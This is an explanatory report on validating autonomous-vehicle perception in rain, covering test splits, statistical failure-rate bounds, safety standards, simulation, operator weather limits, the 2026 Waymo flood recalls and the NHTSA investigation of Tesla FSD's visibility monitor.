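*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, September 2026) chooses for each possible object whether to use the camera, the lidar or both. Its mAP on nuScenes fell from 71.1 in the original recordings to 69.7 in artificial rain. CMT, another detector that combines camera and lidar, fell from 70.3 to 62.6. But the artificial rain may have disturbed the lidar less than real rain does, which would favor a detector that can switch to lidar. PointPillars, which uses only lidar, scored 27.7 with and without the artificial rain,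 although real rain in Kirkland had lowered the same type of detector's average precision by more than a third.

### Why the rain test needs renewing

Once developers add rain to the training data, their old rain split tests how well the model has learned a known kind of rain rather than how it handles an unfamiliar condition. The split is still useful for checking that an update has not made the model worse, but measuring distribution shift requires a new one.

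Suppose a detector scores 0.60 in clear weather and 0.48 on the old rain split. After training on rain from the same city, it scores 0.57 on that split and still 0.60 in clear weather. The training seems to have removed three quarters of the loss. The developers then test both versions in heavier rain in another city:

| Test set | Before rain training | After rain training |
|---|---|---|
| New city, dry | 0.58 | 0.58 |
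| New city, heavier rain | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Loss | 0.16 | 0.11 |

In the new city, the training removed less than a third of the loss. The dry recordings again control for the change of city, and comparing with the old version shows how much the training helped.

The new split should differ from the training data in a way that matters for the planned use of the car:

| New test | What it adds | Comparison needed |
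|---|---|---|
| Heavier rain | Rain rates above those in training | Lighter rain on the same roads |
| Another city | Different streets, road surfaces and traffic | Dry recordings from that city |
| Another season | Different light, vegetation and road conditions | Dry recordings from that season |

If the training data include synthetic rain, the test should use real rain, or at least rain from different software.

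Like the old split, the new one must stay untouched until the model is finished. One solution is to record several rain splits in advance, each on different days, and open a new one for each major release.

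## Does a safety result from clear weather count in rain?

A safety result from clear weather counts in rain only if a test in rain confirms it. Such a test needs many independent rain recordings, and most public data sets have too few. Many dry test miles do not make up for the shortage, because the average over all miles can look excellent while the failure rate in rain remains almost unknown.

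### The failure rate as a sum over conditions

Write w_c for the share of miles that a car drives in condition c, and λ_c for its failure rate per mile in that condition. If every mile belongs to exactly one condition, the overall failure rate is

λ = Σ_c w_c λ_c

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the same sum for the probability that a car fails in a randomly chosen scenario. They take the weights from the operational profile, which describes how often the car meets each situation in use. A test drive measures λ only for the mix of situations in that test. If the car moves to a wetter city, λ can rise even though the car performs as before in each kind of weather.

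Suppose a car drives 10 million test miles without a failure, 3% of them in rain. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in M miles is e^(−λM). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

λ_upper = −ln(0.05) / M ≈ 3.0 / M

| Part of the test | Failure-free miles | Upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All weather | 10,000,000 | 0.30 |
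| Dry | 9,700,000 | 0.31 |
| Rain | 300,000 | 10 |

The figure of 10 is not an estimate of the failure rate in rain. The car may be as safe in rain as on a dry road, but 300,000 miles are too few to show it.

Now the operator wants to use the car in a city where 15% of miles are in rain, and the target is at most 1 failure per million miles. Adding the two bounds with the city's weights gives

0.85 · 0.31 + 0.15 · 10 ≈ 1.8

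The test therefore doesn't show that the car meets the target, although the overall bound of 0.30 seemed to leave plenty of room.

Adding separate bounds is conservative because it assumes the worst in both kinds of weather at once. If both rates were at their bounds, the chance of a failure-free test would be 0.05 · 0.05, or 1 in 400. The highest citywide failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a failure-free test is 1.5 per million miles, which occurs when all the failures are in rain. This rate also misses the target, and no number of extra dry miles would lower it. Another 150,000 failure-free miles in rain would lower it to 1 per million.

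### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask

ISO 21448 is an international standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. A triggering condition, a central term in the standard, is a condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to dangerous behaviour. In the chain of causes that Abrecht and colleagues take from the standard, rain could be the triggering condition for a detector that has never learned how a wet lens changes an image.

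*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work that the standard expects. The manufacturer identifies hazards, sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and searches for weaknesses in the system and the conditions that trigger them. If a weakness is unacceptable, the manufacturer has to improve the system or restrict its use. Otherwise it tests the known dangerous scenarios, provides evidence about unknown ones, and keeps monitoring the cars after release.

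The standard requires more than a low average risk. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the manufacturer must also know of no scenario in which the car could put a particular group of road users at unreasonable risk. In a city where it rarely rains, a car could therefore meet its overall target and still fail the standard because of the danger to cyclists on wet days.

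Putze and colleagues also criticise the standard for leaving much open. Several of its definitions are circular, and its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy all allow a manufacturer to assess risk without numbers. For manufacturers who do use numbers, they propose a sum over triggering conditions T, which in shortened form is

P(harm) ≤ Σ_T P(T) · P(harm given T)

The sign is ≤ because triggering conditions can overlap. A collision in rain at night would count under both rain and darkness.

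These probabilities must be calculated carefully because rain also changes the traffic. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to account for the dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions. Suppose a car meets the end of a traffic jam once every 100 miles on average, and 15% of its miles are in rain. Per 10,000 miles, it would meet 15 jams in rain if rain and jams were independent, but about 35 if jams were three times as frequent per mile in rain as in dry weather.

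The standard also sets no confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's example uses 67%. At that level, the summed bound for the rainy city falls from 1.8 to 0.65 failures per million miles, which meets the target of 1 with the same test miles. A claim that a car meets its target in rain therefore means little unless it states the confidence level.

ISO 21448 contains an example of a statistical safety argument, but Patel and Jung point out that the example assumes a single environment and does not cover others. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, deals with this case more directly. If a learned component meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, its developers have to identify this and report it to the team developing the surrounding system. A supplier whose detector meets its requirements only in dry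 weather would have to report that to the vehicle manufacturer, who could exclude rain from the operational design domain (ODD) or add another safeguard.

Such a report requires numerical limits for the detector to meet. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists sources from which developers should derive the detector's requirements, including the definition of the input space and weaknesses found in operation. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the learned component. The paper says no one has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but may ask the driver to take over. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) also describes the system-level safety analysis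 as a precondition for applying ISO/PAS 8800. A developer therefore can't simply look up how many errors a detector may make in rain.

### A threshold from clear weather, used in rain

In their October 2026 study, Patel and Jung tested whether a detector that meets a limit in clear weather also meets it in rain. They found no earlier test of this kind in the literature on lidar detection. They rejected detections with low average confidence, as described earlier, and also tried a second measure of uncertainty, based on how much the detector's four networks disagreed about the position and size of a box.

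The limit applies to the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones. They calculate this share for each frame and average it over all frames, counting a frame with no accepted detections as zero. The test then works like this:

1. List the candidate thresholds in advance, from the strictest to the most lenient.
2. Test the strictest candidate on clear-weather data. It passes if results this good would have a probability of at most 5% when the true share of wrong detections is above the limit.
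3. Continue with the next candidate until one fails, and keep the last one that passed.
4. Use this threshold unchanged in rain, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there.

The first three steps are a published method called Learn then Test. It guarantees, with a probability of at least 95%, that the chosen threshold keeps to the limit on new data of the same kind. The fixed order of the candidates matters, because a developer who tried a hundred thresholds in any order and kept the most convenient would sometimes pick one that had passed by luck. The guarantee also assumes that the recordings are independent, and it does not extend to rain, which is why the fourth step is necessary. That step has three possible outcomes:

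| Outcome in rain | Position of the interval | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely at or below the limit | Keep the threshold if the detector also meets a separate limit on missed objects |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | Choose a threshold for rain or a common one for both conditions, restrict the ODD, or add another safeguard |
| Not determined | Includes values on both sides of the limit | Record more independent rain sequences and treat rain as unverified |

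If even the strictest candidate fails in clear weather, there is no threshold to transfer.

Before calculating any outcomes, Patel and Jung set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and looser exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. They first counted every frame as independent, and under that assumption thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain only at the exploratory limits. At 10%, the outcome was "not applicable" in at least four of five random splits of the data for at least one of the two uncertainty measures. Thresholds chosen in rain at the same limit were applicable in clear weather in all five splits.

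A threshold can fail at 10% without failing at 1% because the 1% thresholds were so strict that few detections remained. Across all the transfers in the study, thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A detector can meet any limit on wrong detections by reporting almost nothing, so Patel and Jung call for a second limit on missed objects. They had too few frames to select a threshold at 0.1% or 0.01%.

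However, frames from one recording are not independent, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with each sequence as a single observation. Only 5 of the 240 outcomes, which also included changes of distance and data set, were then definite. All five were "applicable" at the 10% limit, and none involved a transfer into rain. Neither of the study's two data sets, nuScenes and KITTI, was large enough to show that the detector met any of the target limits. The failures counted in frames therefore suggest that the threshold may not hold in rain, but the data can't confirm this.

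### Why the ranking score gave no warning

A developer could not have predicted the problem from the AUROC alone. For the confidence-based uncertainty measure, the AUROC was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, so wrong detections were about as easy to tell from correct ones in both. But wrong detections made up a larger share of all detections in rain, 42% compared with 33% in clear weather, before the threshold removed any.

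Let s be the share of wrong detections before the threshold, and let the threshold accept a fraction a of the wrong ones and b of the correct ones. The share of wrong detections among all accepted ones is then

s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

The AUROC depends only on how a and b change with the threshold, not on s. In clear weather, with s = 0.33, the share after the threshold was 12%, so a was about 0.28 times b. If this ratio stays the same and s rises to 0.42, the formula gives 17%, the share Patel and Jung measured in rain. The increase in wrong detections therefore accounts for the entire rise in this share.

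The average over frames rose further, from 9% to 17%, because it also depends on which frames contain the wrong detections. If one frame has nine accepted detections and another has one, a single wrong detection gives an average share of 5.6% when it occurs in the first frame and 50% when it occurs in the second.

These figures count both phantom cars and boxes that overlap a real car too little. The networks were not fully trained on nuScenes, and the detector found only about 40% of the annotated cars. Another detector could do better or worse in rain.

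### How many rain recordings would be enough?

The smallest useful number of recordings follows from the best possible result, a test without any failures. Suppose a detector fails in a share α of independent sequences. The chance that n sequences all pass is (1 − α)^n. To conclude that the true share is below α, with an error probability of at most δ, this chance must be no greater than δ:

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

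n · ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ

Because ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ = 0.05, a limit of 10% requires 29 independent sequences with no failures, and a limit of 1% requires 299. If one sequence fails, the numbers rise to 46 and 473. Patel and Jung show that the bound also applies to the share of wrong detections they measure in each sequence, which can be any value between 0 and 1.

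A developer who also has to choose a threshold needs a second, separate set of sequences. Patel and Jung allow an error probability of only 0.025 for each side of the interval in the final test, which raises the number of sequences needed for that test to 368 at the 1% limit. Adding the 299 for choosing the threshold brings the total to 667 sequences in rain. If a developer counted only one independent recording per rainy day, collecting them would take almost seven years in a city with 100 rainy days a year, or about eight months across ten such cities.

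Public data sets are mostly far smaller:

| Data set | Recordings in rain | At least 29? | At least 299? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, validation part | 24 in daylight | No | No |
| ERF, labelled frames | 4 showers | No | No |
| K-Radar | Fewer than 58 | Possibly | No |
| Waymo's Kirkland set | About 100 | Yes | No |
| Shifts, test part | At most 2,057, including snow and sleet | Yes | Possibly |

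The number for K-Radar is an upper limit, because its 58 sequences cover all kinds of weather. The Kirkland number is estimated from the average length of its recordings. Shifts is the only one that might reach 299, but its scenes contain lists of tracked objects instead of sensor data, so it can't be used to test a detector.

Even these counts may overstate the number of independent sequences, because several nuScenes scenes can come from one drive and the Kirkland recordings may come from only a few wet days. Patel and Jung had to split their 24 rain scenes between choosing thresholds and testing them, which left 9 to 12 for each. With 12 sequences and no failures, the lowest limit on the failure rate a developer could confirm at δ = 0.05 is about 22%.

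Moving nuScenes scenes from training to testing would not provide enough rain scenes either. If rain is as common in its 700 training scenes as in its 150 validation scenes, the two sets together contain about 136 daylight rain scenes. That is less than half of the 299 needed at 1%, and none of them could then be used for training.

### Can other evidence replace miles in rain?

Manufacturers can make rain on a track, simulate it, replay old recordings, or argue from the system's design instead of waiting for a million failure-free miles in rain. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing road tests and concluded that none can fully replace them. But some could greatly reduce the miles needed if their assumptions hold in rain.

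One way is to estimate separately how often a dangerous situation occurs and how often the car fails in it:

failures per mile = (situations per mile) · P(failure given the situation)

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 10,000 miles in rain, and the manufacturer accepts one resulting collision per million miles. The car may then fail in at most 1% of these encounters. Showing that the car meets the collision limit on the road would take about 3 million miles in rain without a failure, while showing that it meets the 1% limit on a track would take 299 runs without a failure. If the manufacturer knows the encounter rate and the failure rate with 95% confidence each, the confidence in the resulting collision rate is at least 90%.

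The saving is real only if the 299 runs represent the encounters with pedestrians that happen on the road. Repeating a run with the same dummy, speed and sprinklers mostly tests the same encounter again. The manufacturer would have to vary the pedestrians, their clothing, the light, the background and the rain, and show that artificial rain affects the sensors and tyres as natural rain does. Betschinske and colleagues identify simplified surroundings as the main weakness of track tests.

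Tests at a few rain rates also don't show how a car behaves at the rates in between. A car that passes at 10 and 50 mm/h could still fail at 30 mm/h. Inferring a pass at 30 requires the car's behaviour to change smoothly with the rain rate, and Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that such smoothness does not hold in general.

### What a simulator must show first

A simulator can run thousands of rainy encounters in a day, but its failure rate has to match the rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a test for this and illustrate it with invented numbers. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Here the confidence is 83%, so it fails. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the confidence to only 91%. After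 the developers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes.

The developers can then run 50,000 scenarios and obtain a rate of about 2.8%, with an interval from 2.7% to 3.0%, but that interval applies only to the simulator. The estimate for the road still comes from 500 scenarios, and the usual formula gives it an interval from about 1.8% to 5.0%. More simulation cannot correct any remaining difference between the simulator and the road.

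Zhao and colleagues warn that passing such a test proves little when failures are rare. Suppose a car fails in 1% of rainy encounters and the developers have road data from 50 of them. The chance of no failures in those 50 is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A simulator that omits the cause of the failures would also show none, so its results would match the road data perfectly. Even when the failure rates match, the simulated car may fail in different situations from the real one. Zhao and colleagues therefore want further evidence, such as evidence about the quality of the physical models. For rain, these models would have to cover water on the lens, reflections from the road, spray and tyre grip.

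Pairing each road test with a simulation of the same scene makes better use of both. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use the simulated results to reduce the uncertainty of an average measured on the road. If ρ is the correlation between the paired results and the number of additional simulations is very large, the variance of the estimate falls to

(1 − ρ²) · Var(F) / n

where F is the result of a road test and n is the number of road tests. With ρ = 0.9, about 190 road tests give the same precision as 1,000 without simulation. With ρ = 0.5, it takes 750. A developer would have to measure ρ in rain, because a simulator that matches dry roads well may match wet ones poorly. Luo and colleagues also stress that their method estimates averages, and that rare extreme cases and known failures need separate tests.

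Agreement between two simulators is easier to check but less informative. *SimFusion* (2026) divides tests between a simple simulator and a more detailed one, and first measures how consistently they agree. If neither simulates spray, both can show a car passing a scenario that a real car would fail.

### Replayed recordings and rainy routes

Developers can also run new software on old recordings from real rain, which avoids repeating the drives when only the software changes. If the manufacturer changes or moves a sensor, the old recordings no longer match what the new car would measure, and Betschinske and colleagues found no validated method for converting them. A different windscreen coating or wiper could cause the same problem in rain. A replay also can't show where the car would have gone if the new software had braked earlier.

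The manufacturer could also seek out rain during testing. If half of the 10 million failure-free miles in the earlier example had been wet, the upper bound for the rainy city would be 0.5 failures per million miles instead of 1.5. The manufacturer would have to weight the results by how often it rains in that city, since the test would contain far more rain than normal driving there. It would also have to show that the wet test miles resemble ordinary wet miles. If test drivers seek out rain mainly on motorways in autumn, the result is weak evidence about a school run in spring. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that calculated how much road testing could be saved by choosing routes this way.

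### What an engineering argument can contribute

A manufacturer may argue that the car is safe in rain because it has several sensors, and a lidar can find a pedestrian whom the camera misses. This is a good reason to expect fewer misses, but rain can affect both sensors at once. Suppose each misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 10% in rain, independently of the other in any given weather. With 15% of pedestrians encountered in rain, each sensor misses 2.35% on average. Multiplying the averages gives a joint miss rate of 0.055%. The correct calculation multiplies the rates within each kind of weather first:

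0.85 · 0.01² + 0.15 · 0.1² ≈ 0.16%

The true joint miss rate is almost three times as high, and nearly all of these misses occur in rain. The manufacturer therefore has to measure how often the sensors fail together in rain before it can rely on the second sensor in its argument.

In theory, experience with an earlier model can also reduce the number of miles needed. Bayesian statistics allow a manufacturer to start from what it already knows and update this with new test results. However, Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted method for turning such knowledge into a starting assumption, and warn that even small software changes can alter a system's behaviour. If most of the experience comes from dry roads, it also provides little evidence about safety in rain.

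Engineering arguments are more convincing when they rely on simple physics and make the task easier. A car that drives more slowly on a wet road needs less distance to stop, and the manufacturer can calculate how much less. The manufacturer can also exclude heavy rain from the car's operational design domain (ODD). In both cases, the manufacturer still has to show that the car recognises the rain in time and measures how far it can see.

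## How have operators and regulators handled rain on public roads?

Robotaxi and truck operators mostly handle rain by restricting when and where their vehicles drive. US regulators have mostly acted after something went wrong. The best-documented failures of 2026 involve floodwater on the road. Floodwater comes with rain, but it is a different problem from the blurred images and lost lidar points that make a detector miss a pedestrian.

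### What can an operator do about rain?

An operator can exclude rain from the ODD, allow it up to a limit, slow the vehicle as conditions worsen, or pause the service when the forecast is bad. Most operators combine several of these.

Nuro runs self-driving cars in the Houston area. Its *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a guide for police and fire crews in Texas, permits autonomous driving on dry or wet roads, in light rain, and in light to moderate fog. If a car encounters heavy rain, heavy fog, snow or ice during a trip, it should enter a "minimal risk condition", stopping safely and waiting for better weather or a remote operator.

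The plan gives no rain rate for either "light" or "heavy", and moderate rain is on neither list. A police officer reading it can't tell whether a car that drives into a moderate shower will keep going or stop. Even researchers disagree on where light rain ends, so a limit in mm/h would remove the ambiguity, but the operator would then need a way to measure the rain where the car is.

The truck company Aurora bases its limit on what its trucks' sensors can detect. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023) describes trucks that constantly assess the range and quality of their sensor data. They usually drive at normal speed in clear weather and slow down if the data get worse. In severe cases, they alert a command center and look for a safe place to stop. Nozzles clean the lenses with air and washer fluid. This approach doesn't depend on a rain rate, and it can also respond to a dirty lens in dry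 weather.

How much a vehicle has to slow down follows from the braking formula. If R is the distance at which the sensors reliably detect an obstacle, t the reaction time and v the speed, the vehicle can stop in time only if

v·t + v² / (2μg) ≤ R

The lidar in the earlier example has its range cut from 80 m to 48 m by rain of 40 mm/h. With a reaction time of half a second and a wet-road friction coefficient of 0.4, the highest safe speed is about 63 km/h. If the software assumes the dry value of 0.7, it calculates 81 km/h. It would then let a car travelling at 72 km/h continue without slowing, even though it had measured the shorter sensing range correctly. A limit based on visibility therefore needs a separate estimate of grip, and it doesn't protect against deep water on the road when the air is clear.

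Slowing down and stopping are also expensive for a freight company. In March 2025, Claims Journal (2025) reported that Aurora planned to add bad weather to the ODD of its driverless trucks. About a year later, the company announced that the trucks could drive without a human in rain, fog and heavy wind. According to the announcement, which the Phoenix business association reposted as *Aurora Triples Driverless Network to 10 Routes and Prepares to Expand* (2026), bad weather had "constrained" Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, one of the few figures available on the effect of weather limits.

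The trade magazine article *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (Overdrive) reported this as weather having "sidelined" the fleet 40% of the time. That is a stronger claim, since a truck that drives more slowly or takes another route is constrained but still working. Either way, Aurora had a strong commercial reason to allow driving in rain. The company claims a perfect safety record over 250,000 driverless miles up to January 2026, but this is weak evidence of safety in rain. Even if all those miles had been wet, having no failures would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 12 per million miles.

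Waymo has responded to severe weather both by stopping individual cars and by pausing its service. In a 2019 blog post, Waymo described cars that come to a safe stop when the weather gets too bad and wait until it improves. By then it had tested in 25 cities, including rainy Kirkland, the source of the lidar recordings discussed earlier. On 25 December 2025, it paused its whole San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported.

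Decisions to pause service for weather can also produce misses and false alarms. An operator that pauses on every warning will sometimes idle its fleet on a day when the streets stay dry, but if it waits for the first flooded street, some cars will already be carrying passengers through the storm.

### The Waymo floods of 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to the recall report Waymo later filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood swept the car into Salado Creek (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026), but nobody was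 hurt.

Waymo restricted its cars the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall, which covers 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to the report, 100% of them have the defect. A fault in shared driving software affects every car that runs it, unlike a mechanical fault, which may affect only some of the cars that leave a factory.

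The restrictions were an interim remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing that remedy.

The next failure came on 20 May, nine days after that letter, when a Waymo car in Atlanta drove a reporter from the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* through several flooded streets and then left her stranded. A video from the same storms showed a Waymo car stalled on North Avenue, with water almost up to its headlights. The interim restrictions had been in force for a month, but they may not have covered these streets. According to a company statement in Transport Topics (2026), Waymo had aimed them at faster roads where flash floods might occur.

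Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026), published on 25 May, reports that the company had also stopped using highways while it worked on a separate problem, how its cars handle construction zones. Waymo told AccuWeather that its cars can drive in heavy rain, but that it may pause them in intense rain or when flash floods are possible. It also promised more software safeguards and tighter limits on driving in areas that could flood.

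On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets across the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson said the company had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. Waymo stopped the service altogether at about 11 a.m., too late for some cars. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said at least five were stuck in flooded streets.

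CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that one robotaxi blocked traffic at the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets and another stood disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger waited half an hour before remote operators moved her car into the right-hand lane. Stopping is the standard fallback for a car that can't continue, but in a flooded junction it obstructs everyone else, including ambulances. Waymo resumed service the next day.

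Waymo paused its Bay Area service ahead of the next storm, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, because of forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and official safety warnings, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The company said that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

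News reports have described the April measures differently. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions a software update that addressed the problem before the Atlanta flood. The May recall documents describe narrower operating limits and new maps, with the permanent remedy still to come. The difference matters because keeping cars away from floods does not improve how they respond when they encounter one.

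### Standing water is not a detection score

In the flood cases, Waymo's cars failed to avoid standing water, but these cases don't measure how accurately the cars' detectors find people and vehicles in rain. In San Antonio, the system detected the water but slowed down instead of stopping. At least part of the fault therefore lay in deciding, the third of the four stages (sensing, understanding, deciding and acting), and a detector with a higher mAP in rain might have made no difference.

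The system may also have failed to judge how deep the water was. Cameras and lidar can detect that a road is wet or flooded, but they can't reliably detect what lies under the surface. The phrase "potentially untraversable" in the recall report suggests some uncertainty about this. Human drivers have the same difficulty, though they can turn round when they are unsure of the depth.

A safety predictor would not solve the problem by itself either. To learn that slowing down but driving on can put the car in a creek, it would need recordings of cars that entered deep water. Those are probably even scarcer than recordings of crashes in ordinary rain.

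A limit on rain rate would not have been enough in San Francisco. Infobae reported that the city centre received 58.7 mm of rain on 18 November. Averaged over 24 hours, that is about 2.4 mm/h, which would count as light rain under the World Meteorological Organization's categories. If it had all fallen within six hours, the average would still be about 10 mm/h, the setting labelled as light in the REHEARSE-3D recordings. Heavier bursts must have occurred, but a street can stay flooded long after a burst ends. The water level depends on drains, slopes and the rain of the past few hours, so an operator needs flood maps and warnings as well as a rain gauge.

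It is also impossible to calculate a failure rate from these events. The recall documents describe one car in San Antonio, and the news reports describe the cars that somebody filmed or counted. Neither gives the number of flooded streets that Waymo's cars recognised and avoided. Five stranded cars out of ten that met deep water would be a much worse result than five out of a thousand.

### Tesla and the failure to notice poor visibility

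The US investigation of Tesla is more relevant to runtime monitors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies on cameras alone. NHTSA began investigating it in October 2024 and upgraded the case on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage after which the agency can press for a recall.

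NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is that Tesla's FSD doesn't detect when its view has worsened or properly warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't recognise the conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the monitor that should have caught this failure also failed.

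Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the monitor the next day. According to the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though this doesn't mean it would have prevented them. The other six would probably have happened anyway.

The investigation mostly concerns glare, fog and airborne dust, so it isn't evidence that FSD fails in rain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, covers only conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear". A footnote gives "general rain" as an example of what windscreen wipers may clear, but rain too heavy for the wipers could still fall within the definition. Wipers are also imperfect, and left a film on the windscreen in the Singapore downpours.

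Rain appears once more in the letter. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla whether his claim is accurate and consistent with what the system has achieved in testing or use.

NHTSA's other requests cover almost exactly what a held-out test would provide. The agency wants the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For two versions of the visibility monitor, it also wants the alarm threshold, the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of examples with fog, glare or dust in the training, validation and test data. If NHTSA added rain to these conditions, the answers would fill much of the gap in what the public knows about production cars.

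Other questions in the letter concern which updates reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates caused the system to miss more real hazards. The letter also covers a 2024 change in which Tesla made the warning for degraded FSD yellow instead of red and removed its chime. This matters because a monitor that detects a problem in time can still fail if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

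Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. In October the case was still at the engineering-analysis stage and covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The preliminary investigation had covered about 2.4 million.

### What do the rules require?

Rules for automated driving generally let the manufacturer choose the weather in which its vehicle may drive, and the vehicle is then expected to keep to that choice. The rules differ in whether an authority checks the choice beforehand.

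Texas, where many of these fleets operate, introduced a state authorisation that took effect on 28 May 2026, Texas Standard reported. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) lists what a commercial operator needs, including insurance, registration, a device that records data for use after a collision, the ability to obey traffic law, and a plan for police and fire crews. Nuro's weather limits come from such a plan. The state publishes many operators' plans on a page called *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Texas DPS, 2026), so the public can read what a company promises, but a promise to stop in heavy rain doesn't show that its vehicles have been tested doing so.

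The deployment rules California introduced in 2018 required manufacturers to name common conditions in which their vehicles could not drive reliably, and gave wet roads, fog and snow as examples. The state can also restrict an operator after incidents. On 17 November 2026, one day before the San Francisco flood, its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways. The order followed incidents in construction zones and around police vehicles and was unrelated to rain, but the state could use the same power to remove wet roads from a company's ODD.

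The United States has no federal approval procedure that an automated driving system must pass before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. Likewise, in the flood recall, the car entered the water, Waymo then narrowed its operating limits, and the regulator's paperwork came last.

European rules rely more on approval in advance. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads. It requires the system to adapt its speed to conditions such as bad weather, and to have a strategy for detecting and compensating for conditions that shorten its detection range, for instance by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. It does not specify a rain rate at which this must happen. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated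 vehicles requires the manufacturer to define the ODD, and the vehicle must recognise when it is leaving the ODD and bring itself to a safe state.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a general standard that automated vehicles should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Such a driver slows down on a wet road and turns back at deep water, so the standard implicitly covers rain. The government planned to bring the full authorisation system into effect in the second half of 2027.

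A car can encounter rain that its model was not trained on while still within its ODD, so requiring it to recognise the edge of the ODD does not guarantee good detection. None of these rules requires a company to publish its detector's miss rate in rain.

### What do crash records show about rain?

For human drivers in the United States, the usual figure is that 21% of crashes are weather-related. Waymo and Aurora both take it from the Department of Transportation, but Aurora writes that these crashes occur in adverse weather, while Waymo writes that weather contributes to them. Aurora's description includes a driver who runs a red light in drizzle because they were distracted by a text message, whereas Waymo's suggests that the drizzle was partly to blame.

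The figure is a share of crashes, so it doesn't show how much more dangerous bad weather is. For that, you also need the share of miles that people drive in it. If c is the share of crashes in adverse weather and m the share of miles, the crash rate in adverse weather divided by the rate in good weather is

[c / (1 − c)] · [(1 − m) / m]

With c = 0.21, the rate is about 2.4 times as high in adverse weather if m = 0.10, 1.5 times as high if m = 0.15, and no different if m = 0.21. Adverse weather also includes snow and fog, so none of these ratios applies to rain alone.

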